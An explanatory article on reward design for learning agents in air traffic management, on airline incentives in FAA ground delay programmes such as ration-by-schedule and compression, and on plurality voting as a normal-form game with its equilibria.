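The agents use the one-line update for independent learners, with a learning rate λ of 0.5. Each agent takes its highest-valued action three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks at random. It doesn't observe the weather, the traffic or the other agents, so it learns a single preferred setting for one traffic scenario that repeats every round. The method is therefore closer to searching for a good plan for that scenario than to training a controller that reacts to events. Tumer lists rapidly changing conditions among the problems researchers would have to solve before anyone used such agents in practice.

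With a learning rate of 0.5, the latest reward makes up half of each estimate, and the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of three rewards. Three rewards are far too few to average out the noise that 19 other agents add to a shared reward, so this setting may have put the shared reward at a disadvantage. However, Tumer and Agogino report that performance was not very sensitive to the learning rate.

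### Turning delay and crowding into one number

In 2007, the system objective was

G = −((1 − α)B + αC)

where B is a penalty for delay, C is a penalty for congestion and α sets their relative weight. In most of the experiments α was 0.5. B counted the aircraft still in a sector after a cut-off time and weighted each by how late it was. C grew exponentially with the number of aircraft over capacity. At each moment, a sector with k aircraft and capacity c added 50e^(0.3(k − c)) to C if it was over capacity. One aircraft too many cost about 67, and ten too many cost about 1,004.

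For spacing and ground delays, the 2008 experiments measured delay against a simulation without agents. An aircraft that crossed a sector at minute 100 in that simulation and at minute 130 with agents added 30 to B. Each diverted aircraft counted as an hour's delay.

The 2012 experiments used G = −(B + αC) with α = 5, and C became the sum of squared excesses over capacity. Squaring penalizes severe crowding less steeply than the exponential formula does. When the excess doubles from 10 to 20 aircraft, the squared penalty rises fourfold, while the exponential one rises about twentyfold. Because the formulas differ, comparing a score of −300 in one experiment with −3,000 in another doesn't show which had smoother traffic.

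Tumer and Agogino also varied α, which sets the relative weights of congestion and delay in G, in the 2007 experiments. When only congestion counted, every method found a perfect solution by setting the spacing so wide that no traffic got through. When both counted, the methods had to balance delay against congestion, and the shared reward and random search did especially badly when the weights were similar.

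Even then, G only penalizes exceeding capacity, so a plan can overfill a sector if this saves enough delay. *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* (Curran and Tumer, 2013) later used an algorithm to enforce capacity as a hard limit and difference rewards for the remaining choices. This approach performed up to 30% better than a greedy scheduling method.

### Estimating what would have happened

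If the designer treats FACET as a black box, an exact difference reward requires one simulation of what the agents did and one more per agent, with that agent's action replaced. With 20 agents, that is 21 simulations a round, or 44,100 over an experiment of 2,100 rounds, compared with 2,100 for the shared reward.

The faster method estimates only the slow part of the calculation. FACET takes seconds to work out the aircraft counts, but turning the counts into a penalty takes microseconds, so the agents estimate how the counts would have changed and then apply the exact penalty formula.

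Let f be the counts FACET produced this round and P the formula that turns counts into G. Agent i took action aᵢ, and its default is cᵢ. The estimated difference reward is

Dᵢ ≈ P(f) − P(f − E[f | aᵢ] + E[f | cᵢ])

E[f | aᵢ] is the average of the counts over past rounds in which the agent chose the same action it has just taken, and E[f | cᵢ] is the average over rounds in which it chose the default. An agent can keep these averages in a small table and update them after every round without extra simulations.

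Suppose a sector has a capacity of 20, G is minus the square of the number of aircraft over capacity, and an agent's default is 50 miles in trail. This round the agent chose no spacing and 26 aircraft ended up in the sector, so G is −36. In past rounds the sector averaged 25 aircraft when the agent chose no spacing and 21 when it chose 50 miles. If the agent had chosen 50 miles this round, the estimated count would therefore be 26 − 25 + 21 = 22 aircraft, and G would be −4. The agent's difference reward is −36 − (−4) = −32.

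In the next round, the agent chooses 50 miles, but the other agents let more traffic through and the count is 27. The shared reward is −49, which makes the spacing look like a mistake. The difference reward is 0 because the agent took its default. That is much better than −32, so the agent correctly learns that spacing helps.

Tumer and Agogino also tried a second estimate that replaces E[f | cᵢ] with the average over all past rounds, regardless of what the agent did. This average draws on more data, so it is less noisy. If the average were 23 in the example, the agent would receive −20 for choosing no spacing and +32 for choosing 50 miles in the busier round. The second estimate did slightly better than the first with every number of agents they tried except 50.

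Both estimates assume that each agent adds to or subtracts from the counts independently of the others. They also need enough past rounds to be accurate. Early in training, agents using them did no better than those using the shared reward.

### Results with 300 aircraft

In the main 2007 test, 200 aircraft headed for one crowded point and 100 for another in a different part of the country. Twenty agents set the spacing. The results are averages over 30 trials. Random search, which Tumer and Agogino call Monte Carlo estimation, generated random sets of actions and kept the best. The 2012 experiments included a similar comparison with the new objective.

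| Method | Simulations | G in 2007 | G in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −219.9 | −3,757 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | −232.5 | −4,282 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | −412.6 | −5,109 |
| Random search | 2,100 | −639.0 | −6,492 |

The 2007 figure for the estimated reward comes from the version that uses the overall average. The other version scored −234.4, which is practically the same.

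The exact difference reward scored best, but with 21 times as many simulations. With equal numbers of simulations, the estimated reward beat the shared reward by 44% in 2007 and 16% in 2012. When limited to 2,100 simulations, enough for 100 rounds, the exact reward scored −277.0 in 2007. That was a third better than the shared reward, whose agents had 21 times as many rounds to learn, but worse than either estimate. It was therefore better to use the simulations for more practice with an approximate reward than for less practice with an exact one.

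The ranking stayed much the same with 50 agents and across the range of team sizes in the 2007 study. This fits the earlier argument about noise, although the study tested far fewer agents than the thousands that Tumer says a national system would need.

These scores are for the best policies each method found, not the agents' average performance. The difference matters because the agents kept exploring. With 40 agents and three actions each, as in the 2008 experiments, about seven agents in a typical round take an action other than their favourite, and all 40 take their favourites only about once in 1,500 rounds. The best result is useful to someone who wants a plan and can check it in a simulator before using it, but it is a weaker guide to how well the agents would manage live traffic while still learning.

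### When two agents control the same aircraft

The estimate's independence assumption fails if an aircraft passes through several fixes. Agogino and Tumer give the example of four agents that can each divert half of the same traffic. If the other three have already done so, only an eighth of the aircraft remain on the original route, and the fourth agent can divert only about 6% of the total. An estimate that ignores the other three would put that figure at 50%.

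To solve this, Agogino and Tumer grouped agents that handle the same aircraft. Each agent still receives credit for its own action, but its table now has an entry for every combination of actions in its group. With three actions each, a pair of agents has nine combinations and a group of five has 243. Most flights pass through only a few fixes, so they expected the groups to stay small enough in many real problems.

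The experiments also tested a method that doesn't require estimating the averages from experience. If the agents don't interact, the designer can run one simulation in advance for each action of each agent, plus one more, and then calculate every difference reward exactly. For 40 agents with three actions each, this takes 121 simulations. The method also works for groups, but it needs more simulations because it has to cover each combination.

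The main 2008 scenario again had 300 aircraft and two crowded areas, but with 40 agents, most paired with another agent on the same route. With each type of action, all the difference rewards did better than the shared reward. Group rewards with counterfactuals calculated in advance did best, improving on the earlier methods by up to 20%. Group rewards estimated from experience started more slowly because the agents had larger tables to fill, but they eventually reached a high score when agents controlled the spacing.

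In a harder test, 100 aircraft flew through two crowded areas in a row, and an agent at each could divert them. Too many diversions would create a third crowded area. The precomputed group reward did significantly better than the rewards that ignored the interaction, but the estimated group reward did not. Agogino and Tumer attributed this to inaccurate estimates, which cancelled out the benefit of accounting for the interaction.

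Another test varied the number of agents handling each aircraft from one to five. With one agent per aircraft, all the difference rewards performed almost equally well. The advantage of group rewards grew with the size of the group, as one would expect if the error comes from ignoring the other agents.

### Chicago and New York

The 2012 experiments also ran FACET simulations on historical traffic, with 1,297 aircraft in the Chicago data and 1,577 in the New York data. These traffic patterns came from real days instead of a scenario built to produce one or two clear bottlenecks.

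In Chicago, the estimated difference reward did no better than the shared reward. This exception is important because the estimate is the version that would be practical to compute in a large system. One possible reason is that real routes cross and merge, so the agents' effects on the aircraft counts no longer simply add up. The estimates may also have been too noisy, as in the test with two crowded areas in a row. The proof of alignment doesn't cover inaccurate estimates, and the Chicago result makes the success with 300 artificial flights less reassuring.

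In other simulations of the New York area, agents only made suggestions to human controllers. In *Learning Indirect Actions in Complex Domains*, Agogino and Tumer (2009) report that the suggestions improved overall performance by up to 20% compared with the controllers alone. The benefit declined gradually as fewer controllers followed them.

### Where the 80% comes from

In this work's best-known result, agents with personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with agents using the shared reward. In the 2012 table, however, the exact difference reward improves on the shared reward by only about 26%, from −5,109 to −3,757.

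The two figures probably come from different tasks. The 2012 table is about spacing, while the 80% seems to come from ground delays. It had already appeared in 2008, in Tumer and Agogino's *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, which summarised results for all three types of action. An 80% reduction means that one penalty is five times as large as the other. The plotted scores run from about −900 to −1,700 for spacing and from −500 to −1,100 for rerouting, so a fivefold difference is possible only for ground delays, where they run from −500 to −3,500. The paper also says that the shared reward did particularly poorly with ground delays, because the effect of each agent's choice depended so much on the other agents.

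The "up to 80%" figure appears to describe the task on which the shared reward did worst, and 26% is the result for an easier task. The 2007 paper claims reductions in congestion of up to 45% compared with the shared reward and 67% compared with random search, but its table gives 47% and 66% for G, which includes delay as well as congestion. If the headline percentages follow the same pattern, neither 80% nor 26% is a reduction in congestion alone.

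The papers also compare the agents with random search, which they call "a current industry approach". The reported improvement over it in the 2012 experiments was up to 90%. But 40 agents with three actions each have about 12 billion billion possible joint actions, and a few hundred or thousand random guesses cover almost none of them. Beating random search shows that the agents learned something useful, but not that they would have done better than experienced traffic managers or a purpose-built scheduling program.

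### Credit assignment, not selfishness

Every personalised reward in the comparisons was either a difference reward, which is aligned with G, or an approximation of one. The agents were working on a cooperative problem throughout, and the experiments compared ways of telling them how much they had contributed, so the results don't show that individual incentives work better than a common goal.

None of the experiments tested a purely local reward. A simple one would penalise each agent for delays to aircraft approaching its own fix. Each agent would then learn never to impose spacing, because spacing delays its own traffic and mainly helps sectors further along the route. Without spacing, the crowded sectors would stay crowded. Better credit assignment would not fix this failure of alignment, which is like the one in the two-road driving example.

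The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a shared reward can be too noisy for simple learners, even in a realistic simulator and with as few as 20 agents. They don't show what happens when agents have goals of their own, or that G was the right goal. Tumer and Agogino acknowledge that their objective ignores fairness between airlines, and that minimising total delay could disadvantage some companies or regions. For example, a plan that delays ten flights from a single airline by an hour each has the same G score as one that spreads those delays over ten airlines, if crowding is the same.

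## What changes when airlines pursue their own interests?

The agents in the FACET experiments pursued only the rewards their designers gave them, but the aircraft they held back belong to airlines with interests of their own. An airline knows things that traffic managers don't, such as whether a flight has a mechanical fault or its crew is about to reach the legal limit on working hours. The managers need this information to use scarce runway time well, but an airline may do better by keeping it private.

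Ho and Rodivilov (2017), in *Airport Slot Allocation Problems*, cite estimates that flight delays cost airlines $8.3 billion in 2007, when their profits were $5 billion.

### Ground delay programmes

When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft an airport can land, the FAA starts a ground delay programme, typically hours in advance. The programme holds flights at their departure airports so that they don't have to queue in the air. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) describes an airport that can normally land 60 flights an hour but has to cut this to 30. The FAA replaces 60 one-minute landing slots with 30 two-minute slots and decides which flights get them.

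Until the late 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration used a procedure called Grover–Jack, which prioritized flights by when airlines reported they could depart. Suppose an airport normally lands a flight every 10 minutes but can now land only one every 20. Three airlines, Red, Blue and Green, have five flights due. Red 1 has a mechanical fault and can't land before 9:35.

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Earliest possible arrival | Slot if Red reports the fault | Slot if Red stays silent |
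|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Green 1 | 9:10 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:20 |
| Red 1 | 9:20 | 9:35 | 10:00 | 9:40 |
| Blue 2 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 9:40 | 10:00 |
| Red 2 | 9:40 | 9:40 | 10:20 | 10:20 |

If Red reports the fault, Red 1 drops behind Blue 2 and lands at 10:00. If Red says nothing, Red 1 gets the 9:40 slot, which it can still use. Reporting the fault therefore delays Red 1 by 20 minutes and benefits a rival. People in the industry called this the "double penalty", because the fault delayed the flight once and the programme delayed it again. Schummer and Vohra quote the FAA's account of the result, which was that "The airlines would simply not send in information" that would clearly hurt them.

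That silence could waste runway time. If the fault had kept Red 1 from landing until 9:50, the 9:40 slot would have gone unused while other aircraft waited on the ground. Cancellations raise a similar problem. If a rule gives slots only to flights still due to operate, an airline that reports a cancellation early loses a slot it might have used for another of its flights.

### Ration-by-schedule and compression

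The FAA and the airlines redesigned the system in the 1990s under the name Collaborative Decision Making. Airlines began sending live information about delays and cancellations, and their operations centres received the same picture of traffic as the FAA's specialists. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) dates the first trials to January 1998, at San Francisco and Newark.

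The new system first assigns slots through ration-by-schedule, which ranks flights by their original scheduled arrival times. In the example, this produces the last column of the table whether or not Red reports the fault. An airline can receive a slot even for a flight it has already cancelled, and may then give that slot to another of its flights.

If the airline has no flight that can use a vacant slot, an algorithm called compression looks for one elsewhere. It works through the vacant slots from the earliest to the latest:

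1. It looks for a later flight from the same airline that could use the slot, and moves that flight up.
2. If there isn't one, it moves up the next flight from any other airline that could use the slot.
3. The airline that gave up the slot receives the one that the other flight has just left, and the search continues from there.

Suppose Red cancels Red 1, and Red 2 is late and can't land before 9:50. Red can't use the 9:40 slot, so Blue 2 moves into it from 10:00. Red gets the 10:00 slot and moves Red 2 into it from 10:20. Both flights land 20 minutes earlier, so reporting the cancellation helps both airlines.

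Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline can't gain under compression by lying about when its flights could arrive. An airline that reports too late a time may miss a slot it could have used, and one that reports too early a time may receive a slot it can't use. In their proof, an airline gains only if at least one of its flights moves earlier and none moves later. Real airlines may accept a longer delay for a small aircraft to get a large one in sooner, and Ho and Rodivilov cite later work showing that airlines that make such trade-offs can gain by lying.

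### Measured effects

Ball and colleagues estimated that, with the airlines' new messages, the FAA learned of cancellations on average 48 minutes before the planned departure, rather than 29 minutes after it, an improvement of 77 minutes. This was a cautious estimate, because they assumed that the old system would have detected a missing flight as soon as its departure time passed.

Better incentives may not explain the whole improvement. Before the redesign, an airline could report a cancellation only by telephone or through a message swapping one flight for another, so some of the gain probably came from easier reporting. Airlines' predictions of departure times also improved on days with ground delay programmes, but that trend had started before the trials.

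Between January 1998 and July 1999, the FAA ran compression 1,385 times in 539 ground delay programmes. It reduced planned delay by 12.7% on average, saving about 3.2 million minutes in total. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have saved about half of this by rearranging their own flights, as the old rules already allowed. The other half, about 1.6 million minutes, required exchanges between airlines. These figures cover delay assigned on the ground, and Ball and colleagues did not establish whether extra delay in the air offset some of the saving.

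### How an airline can still gain by hiding a slot

Compression gives airlines a reason to release slots they can't use, but not in every case. A US Department of Transportation memo from 1996 was already asking what to do about an airline that "sits on a slot" it does not plan to use. Schummer and Vohra show that this can pay. In their example, using the same three airline names, Red has vacant slots 1 and 3, and Blue has vacant slot 2. The other slots are occupied as follows:

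| Flight's airline | Earliest usable slot | Starting slot | Final slot if Red releases both | Final slot if Red hides slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Red | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Blue | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

If Red releases slot 1, compression moves Blue's flight from slot 7 into it and gives Red slot 7 in return, which is too late to help. Blue then trades slot 2 for Green's slot 4. If Red hides slot 1 by pretending a flight will use it, Blue fills slot 2 with its own flight from slot 7. Green's flight is now available for a trade with Red, so Red exchanges slot 3 for slot 4 and lands one place earlier. The other three flights each land one place later than if Red had been honest.

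Schummer and Vohra leave open how often such opportunities arise. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last* adds that an airline caught doing this would probably be punished, so such a small gain would hardly be worth the risk. The example shows a gap in the algorithm but is not evidence that airlines exploit it.

*Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) considers rules that never leave an airline worse off than it was with its initial slots. No such rule can always produce a fully efficient schedule, meaning one that nobody could improve without making some airline worse off, and also remove the incentive to delay a flight deliberately. Efficiency also conflicts with removing the incentive to misstate delay costs or to hide cancellations. Schummer and Abizada therefore settle for the weaker goal of leaving no empty slot that a flight could move into. Under their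 alternative rules, a cancellation never makes any remaining flight later, and airlines have a strong incentive to report it promptly.

Ho and Rodivilov avoid this conflict by adding the assumption that each airline ranks its flights by importance and would never accept a longer delay to a more important flight, however much time that saved on less important ones. They prove that, under this assumption, a different trading procedure can be fully efficient while making honest reporting each airline's best strategy. The assumption may not hold, since an airline might well let its most important flight wait one more minute to save an hour on the next most important.

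### Trading and bargaining

Even if airlines report their arrival times honestly, the FAA can't tell from those times what a delay costs. Suppose a 20-minute delay would cost Red $2,000 because passengers would miss connections, but would cost Blue only $400. If Red has the later slot, swapping would save $1,600 overall. Blue would agree for any payment above $400, and Red would pay up to $2,000. But Blue has a reason to exaggerate its cost and Red has a reason to understate its gain.

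Groves payments are designed to remove this incentive to lie, but airlines have resisted using money to trade slots during disruptions. Schummer and Vohra list several reasons. Weather changes quickly, so the gains are uncertain. Airlines would have to invest in staff and systems for trading, and they would reveal how much they value each slot. Flights to small communities might be priced out, and airlines might hold on to slots in order to sell them.

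Barter avoids some of these problems. An existing procedure called slot credit substitution lets an airline offer to trade one of its slots for another airline's. Schummer and Vohra call the procedure unwieldy because it requires a separate request and another airline seeking a trade at the same time. The outcome also depends on who chooses the trading partner. In one of their examples, compression moves one airline's flight to slot 3 and another's to slot 2, while a direct trade between the two airlines would have put them in slots 2 and 1.

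Baek and Balakrishnan (2019) note that, apart from arrangements for cancellations, airlines can swap slots only among their own flights. Such swaps are often impossible, especially for smaller airlines, because a flight can't leave before its original departure time. An airline with 50 flights in a programme has many more possible swaps than one with two flights.

### Flights that learn their own delays

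Some later learning systems make each flight an agent. Kravaris, Spatharis and colleagues tested this approach in *Resolving Congestions in the Air Traffic Management Domain via Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using flight plans for five busy days over Spain in 2016, with about 5,400 to 6,000 flights a day. Before the day's operations began, agents chose how long to wait on the ground so that no sector would exceed its hourly capacity. Air traffic controllers would deal with later problems.

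The reward for flight i is

Rᵢ = Cᵢ − 20 × DCᵢ

where DCᵢ is the estimated cost in euros of the flight's own delay, based on its length and the type of aircraft. If the flight passes through overcrowded sectors, Cᵢ is −81 for every minute it spends there. Otherwise, Cᵢ is a fixed bonus. Leaving the bonus aside, a minute of waiting reduces the reward more than a minute in a crowded sector does if the wait costs more than about €4.

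This reward is not fully aligned with the group's total, although Kravaris and colleagues describe it as highly aligned. Suppose 35 flights each spend 10 minutes in a sector with room for 34. Each receives a penalty of 810, so delaying any one of them would remove penalties totalling 28,350. But a flight counts only its own 810, so if waiting would add a penalty of 1,000, it will prefer that another flight wait. The reward leaves out the relief that one flight's delay brings to the others, much as the ten drivers' travel times left out the delay they caused.

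Kravaris and colleagues compared independent learners with collaborative learners, which shared rewards with flights they might meet in a crowded sector and learned values for pairs of flights. They compared both with the delays set by EUROCONTROL, Europe's Network Manager. The table gives the average delay per flight in minutes, counting delays under four minutes as zero.

| Day in 2016 | Network Manager | Independent learners | Collaborative learners |
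|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 1.66 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| 12 July | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 4 August | 0.38 | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| 13 August | 1.15 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 3 September | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Both learning methods removed all the predicted overcrowding on all five days. The collaborative learners caused less delay on four days and almost the same delay on 3 September, when they delayed 203 flights on average and the other learners delayed 350. Sharing rewards probably helped because each flight then took some account of its neighbours' penalties.

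The learners compare less favourably with the Network Manager. Kravaris and colleagues say that learning considerably reduced average delay in most cases, but their figures show this only for 12 July. The Network Manager's plans left many sectors overcrowded because it relies on controllers to handle some of the problem later. On 4 August, its plans resolved only two of 33 cases of overcrowding. The learners therefore solved a stricter problem, but usually with more delay.

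In another test, flights to Spain's five busiest airports, about 30% of the total, had a lower maximum delay than the others. With a limit of 15 minutes or more, both methods still removed all the overcrowding on 2 July. With a limit of five minutes, two or three cases of overcrowding remained. The experimenters chose these limits and did not test what would happen if airlines set them. Each airline would then have a reason to claim that its flights could hardly wait.

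In *A Deep Ensemble Method for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues trained aircraft to adjust their speed in flight. Each aircraft received penalties for coming too close to another, flying in a crowded area, falling behind schedule and straying from its most fuel-efficient speed. In a EUROCONTROL simulator with thousands of aircraft, their method significantly outperformed three alternatives. But all the aircraft used the same learned policy, and the designers set the weight of each penalty.

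In both systems, the agents represent flights with separate interests, but the designers write their rewards. An airline that owned its agent could change the reward to give its own delays more weight, or replace the learning algorithm. The experiments show how a central planner might coordinate flights with different costs, but not how competing airlines would behave.

### What traffic managers use now

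Ground delay programmes remain a standard tool. The latest listed changes to the FAA order that governs them are dated 22 January 2026, and the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* has separate sections on ground delay programmes, crowded airspace programmes and a scheme for alternative routes. In Europe, Kravaris and colleagues describe delaying flights bound for crowded airspace on a first-come, first-served basis.

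Certification is another obstacle for learning systems in safety-critical work. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as an open problem, since regulators would need evidence that a system built on a neural network behaves safely. Ration-by-schedule is much easier to check, because an airline can work out from the published schedule which slot each flight should get.

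Regulators can also limit what airlines do without trying to change what they want. An FAA order (2026) temporarily capped scheduled flights at Chicago O'Hare and divided them among airlines according to their approved summer 2025 schedules. Like ration-by-schedule, this method uses a record that airlines can no longer change. But if airlines expect regulators to use it again, they may have a reason to schedule more flights than they need. The 1996 memo raised a similar concern about airlines creating extra flights to gain slots.

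### Which parts of reward design survive?

The FAA can't give an airline a difference reward, but it can use the same idea of separating what an agent receives from what it can manipulate. A difference reward does this by subtracting a term that the agent's action can't change. Ration-by-schedule does it by basing the initial slots on a timetable fixed in advance, so an airline doesn't lose its place by reporting a fault. Compression then gives the airline a better slot in return for one it can't use, which in many cases aligns its interest with the group's.

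The designer can no longer decide how much each goal matters. Tumer and Agogino could choose how much weight to give congestion relative to delay, and Kravaris and colleagues could multiply a flight's delay cost by 20. The FAA can count minutes of delay but doesn't ask airlines what those minutes cost, so it can try to fill every usable slot but can't tell which schedule would have the lowest total cost.

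Airlines also have claims that software agents don't. In the bar problem, the best result for G left 132 agents on one overcrowded night, and nobody needed their consent. An airline would not accept permanently bad slots just because they helped its competitors, so a workable rule has to protect what each airline already has, even when a different allocation would reduce total delay costs.

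## How does a voting game differ from other normal-form games?

Much like the FAA, an election designer can change only the rule, because the participants bring their own preferences. An election is a normal-form game if voters cast their ballots once and everyone knows how much each voter values each candidate. The voters are the players, the possible ballots are their actions, and every combination of ballots gives each voter a payoff. Elections differ from most other normal-form games because their payoffs follow an unusual pattern and because voters usually know little about each other's preferences.

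### Ballots, winners and preferences

A voting rule alone is not a game, because it determines who wins but not how much anyone likes the result. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, uses the term game form for "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". If Aᵢ is the set of ballots open to voter i and C is the set of candidates, the game form is a function

f: A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ → C

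Adding each voter's preferences over the candidates turns it into a game.

Every normal-form game consists of a game form, which assigns an outcome to each combination of actions, and the players' preferences over those outcomes. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) give a game form with a different outcome in each of its 12 cells, and point out that it can represent any game with three actions for one player and four for the other. The prisoner's dilemma similarly has a different pair of prison sentences in each of its four cells. In an election, however, many cells contain the same outcome.

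### Five voters and three candidates

Suppose five voters choose between A, B and C under plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |

The five ballots can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, but there are only three outcomes. A wins in 111 combinations, B in 81 and C in 51, and these differences come entirely from the tie-breaking rule. Each voter therefore has only three different payoffs, whereas a player in an arbitrary game of this size could have 243.

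If everyone votes sincerely, that is, for their favourite, A and B get two votes each and C gets one, so A wins the tie. Yet three of the five voters rank A last, and A would lose a two-way contest against either B or C. B would beat A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, which makes B the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. B also has the highest Borda score. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it, so B scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, while A and C score 4 each.

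### Most ballots change nothing

A voter's payoff depends only on who wins, whereas each of the ten drivers in the earlier road example had a journey time that depended on the road they took. An election resembles a team with a shared reward in that every voter gets the same winner, but A's victory is the best result for voters 1 and 2 and the worst for the other three.

A ballot therefore matters only if the voter is pivotal, meaning that changing the ballot would change the winner. For any one of the five voters, the other four ballots can combine in 81 ways, and in 39 the voter's choice makes no difference. In the other 42, some switches still leave the winner unchanged. Overall, about 60% of the possible changes by a single voter do not affect the winner.

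Pivotal voters are rarer in larger elections. With two candidates and 101 voters, a voter is pivotal only if the other 100 split evenly. The chance of this is about 8% if those 100 vote by coin toss, and about 1% if each backs the front-runner with probability 60%. In most rounds, a voter who learns from results would therefore get the same reward however they voted.

### What the ballots leave out

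Plurality ballots show at most each voter's first choice. In the table, voter 5 ranks B above A and can elect B instead of A by voting for B. If voter 5 ranked A above B, the sincere ballots would be the same and A would still win, but nobody could gain by changing their vote. The other voters can't tell from the sincere ballots which of these two games they are playing.

Even a complete ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter feels. Suppose voters 1 and 2 value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other three value their first, second and last choices at 2, 1 and 0. Total welfare is then 20 under A, 7 under B and 4 under C, so A is the best candidate by that measure, although the rankings haven't changed. The Borda score measures welfare only if each step down the ranking lowers the outcome's value by the same amount for every voter. The case for B as the best choice in this election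 therefore depends on counting voters equally and ignoring how strongly they feel.

Rankings also give too little information if a coin decides ties, because a voter who ranks A over B over C may or may not prefer a certain win for B to an even chance of A or C. Alphabetical tie-breaking avoids this problem but favours A. If the rule instead favoured the last name in the alphabet, the same sincere ballots would elect B. Analysts of the prisoner's dilemma usually take its outcomes as given, but a committee can change its tie-breaking rule before anyone votes.

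### Electing a candidate nobody wants

Suppose there is also a candidate D, whom all five voters rank last, and all five vote for D. If one voter switches to A, D still wins 4 to 1. No voter can gain by changing their own ballot, so the unanimous vote for the worst candidate is a Nash equilibrium. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that, with at least three voters, a unanimous vote for any candidate is an equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences. With two voters, a switch would produce a tie, which D could lose.

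The original election with three candidates has 61 pure Nash equilibria among its 243 combinations of ballots. A wins in 31 of them, B in 18 and C in 12. Sincere voting is not an equilibrium, because voter 5 would gain by switching to B. Equilibrium rules out even less when there are many voters. Meir notes in *Iterative Voting* (2017) that the initial outcome is then almost always an equilibrium, whether or not the voters were sincere.

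These equilibria are weak because a voter who abandons D loses nothing, whereas a driver who leaves an equilibrium usually loses time. Researchers have therefore looked for reasonable assumptions about what voters do when their ballot cannot change the outcome.

### Ruling out unreasonable ballots

One approach assumes that voters avoid weakly dominated ballots. A ballot is weakly dominated if some other ballot never gives the voter a worse result and sometimes gives a better one. In these examples, a vote for one's last choice is weakly dominated, so the assumption rules out the unanimous vote for D.

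In the three-candidate election, this removes all but two of the 61 equilibria. Voters 3, 4 and 5 won't vote for A. Voters 1 and 2 always vote for A, because a vote for A keeps C out whenever a vote for B would, and never gives them a worse winner. Voters 3, 4 and 5 can then defeat A only by all voting for the same candidate. In one equilibrium all three vote for B, and in the other all three vote for C. When all three vote for C, voters 3 and 4 would prefer B, but if only one of them switches, A and C tie and A wins. They are in the same position as the parcel robots that keep meeting at the gate.

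Truth bias instead adds a tiny bonus to a voter's payoff for a sincere ballot, so the voter supports someone other than their favourite only if this improves the result. D can no longer win with everybody's vote, because each voter would switch back to their favourite. The three-candidate election still has the same two equilibria, because voters 3, 4 and 5 vote insincerely only where their ballots are needed to keep A out.

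Lazy voters get the tiny bonus for abstaining. This also rules out D, but it can leave the game with no equilibrium. If nobody votes in the three-candidate election, A wins the zero-vote tie, so voter 3 would vote for B. Voter 1 would then vote for A and force a tie, which A wins. Elkind and colleagues prove that, with alphabetical tie-breaking, at most one lazy voter casts a ballot in any equilibrium. No single ballot is stable in this election, so it has no equilibrium.

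Neither bias guarantees a good winner. Elkind and colleagues show that, with some tie-breaking rules, voters of either kind can elect a candidate whom everyone likes less than some other candidate. The gap in sincere support between the honest winner and the equilibrium winner can grow in proportion to the number of voters. These are worst cases, though, and they also cite simulations in which most equilibria with truth-biased voters had good social welfare.

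### Voting on an uncertain poll

Truth bias also fails to explain a common kind of tactical voting. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) describes a poll of 100 voters with 45 for a, 40 for b and 15 for c. A supporter of c whose second choice is b might well switch to b. But if the figures are exact, one vote can't close the five-vote gap between a and b, so a truth-biased voter stays with c.

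The alternative, local dominance, allows for errors in the poll. The voter considers a set S of possible results, each listing every candidate's vote total, without attaching probabilities to them. One ballot locally dominates another if it gives the voter a better winner for at least one result in S and a worse winner for none. If each total could be off by ten votes, a and b might be tied but c can't win, so for a voter who prefers b to a, a vote for b locally dominates a vote for c. A supporter of c whose second choice is a would switch to a for the same reason.

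A voting equilibrium, in this theory, is a set of ballots in which nobody's ballot is locally dominated. What this rules out depends on the size of S, the set of vote totals the voter considers possible. If the voter treats the totals as exact, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If the voter considers every total possible, it excludes only ballots that are weakly dominated in the ordinary sense. Between these extremes, a voter only has to decide which candidates are still in the race, which is more realistic than having to calculate the probability of every tie.

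Local dominance alone does not eliminate the unanimous vote for D. If D's lead is so large that voters, even allowing for their uncertainty, see D as the only possible winner, no voter can do better with another ballot. Meir and colleagues therefore add truth bias or laziness for voters who see no chance of affecting the result. Even then, every voter might end up voting for their second-to-last choice. This can happen if all voters rank the same two candidates at the bottom but split about evenly over which is worse, so that each votes for the one they dislike less to keep the other out.

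### Can a better rule make honesty safe?

If the five voters submitted full rankings and the highest Borda score won, B would win and no single voter could gain by lying. In some other elections, though, voters can gain by lying under the Borda rule. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If one of the first three voters moves B to last place, B falls to 6 points and A wins the tie. The French Academy of Sciences tried the rule and dropped it because of such manipulation. Its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men", as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) recounts.

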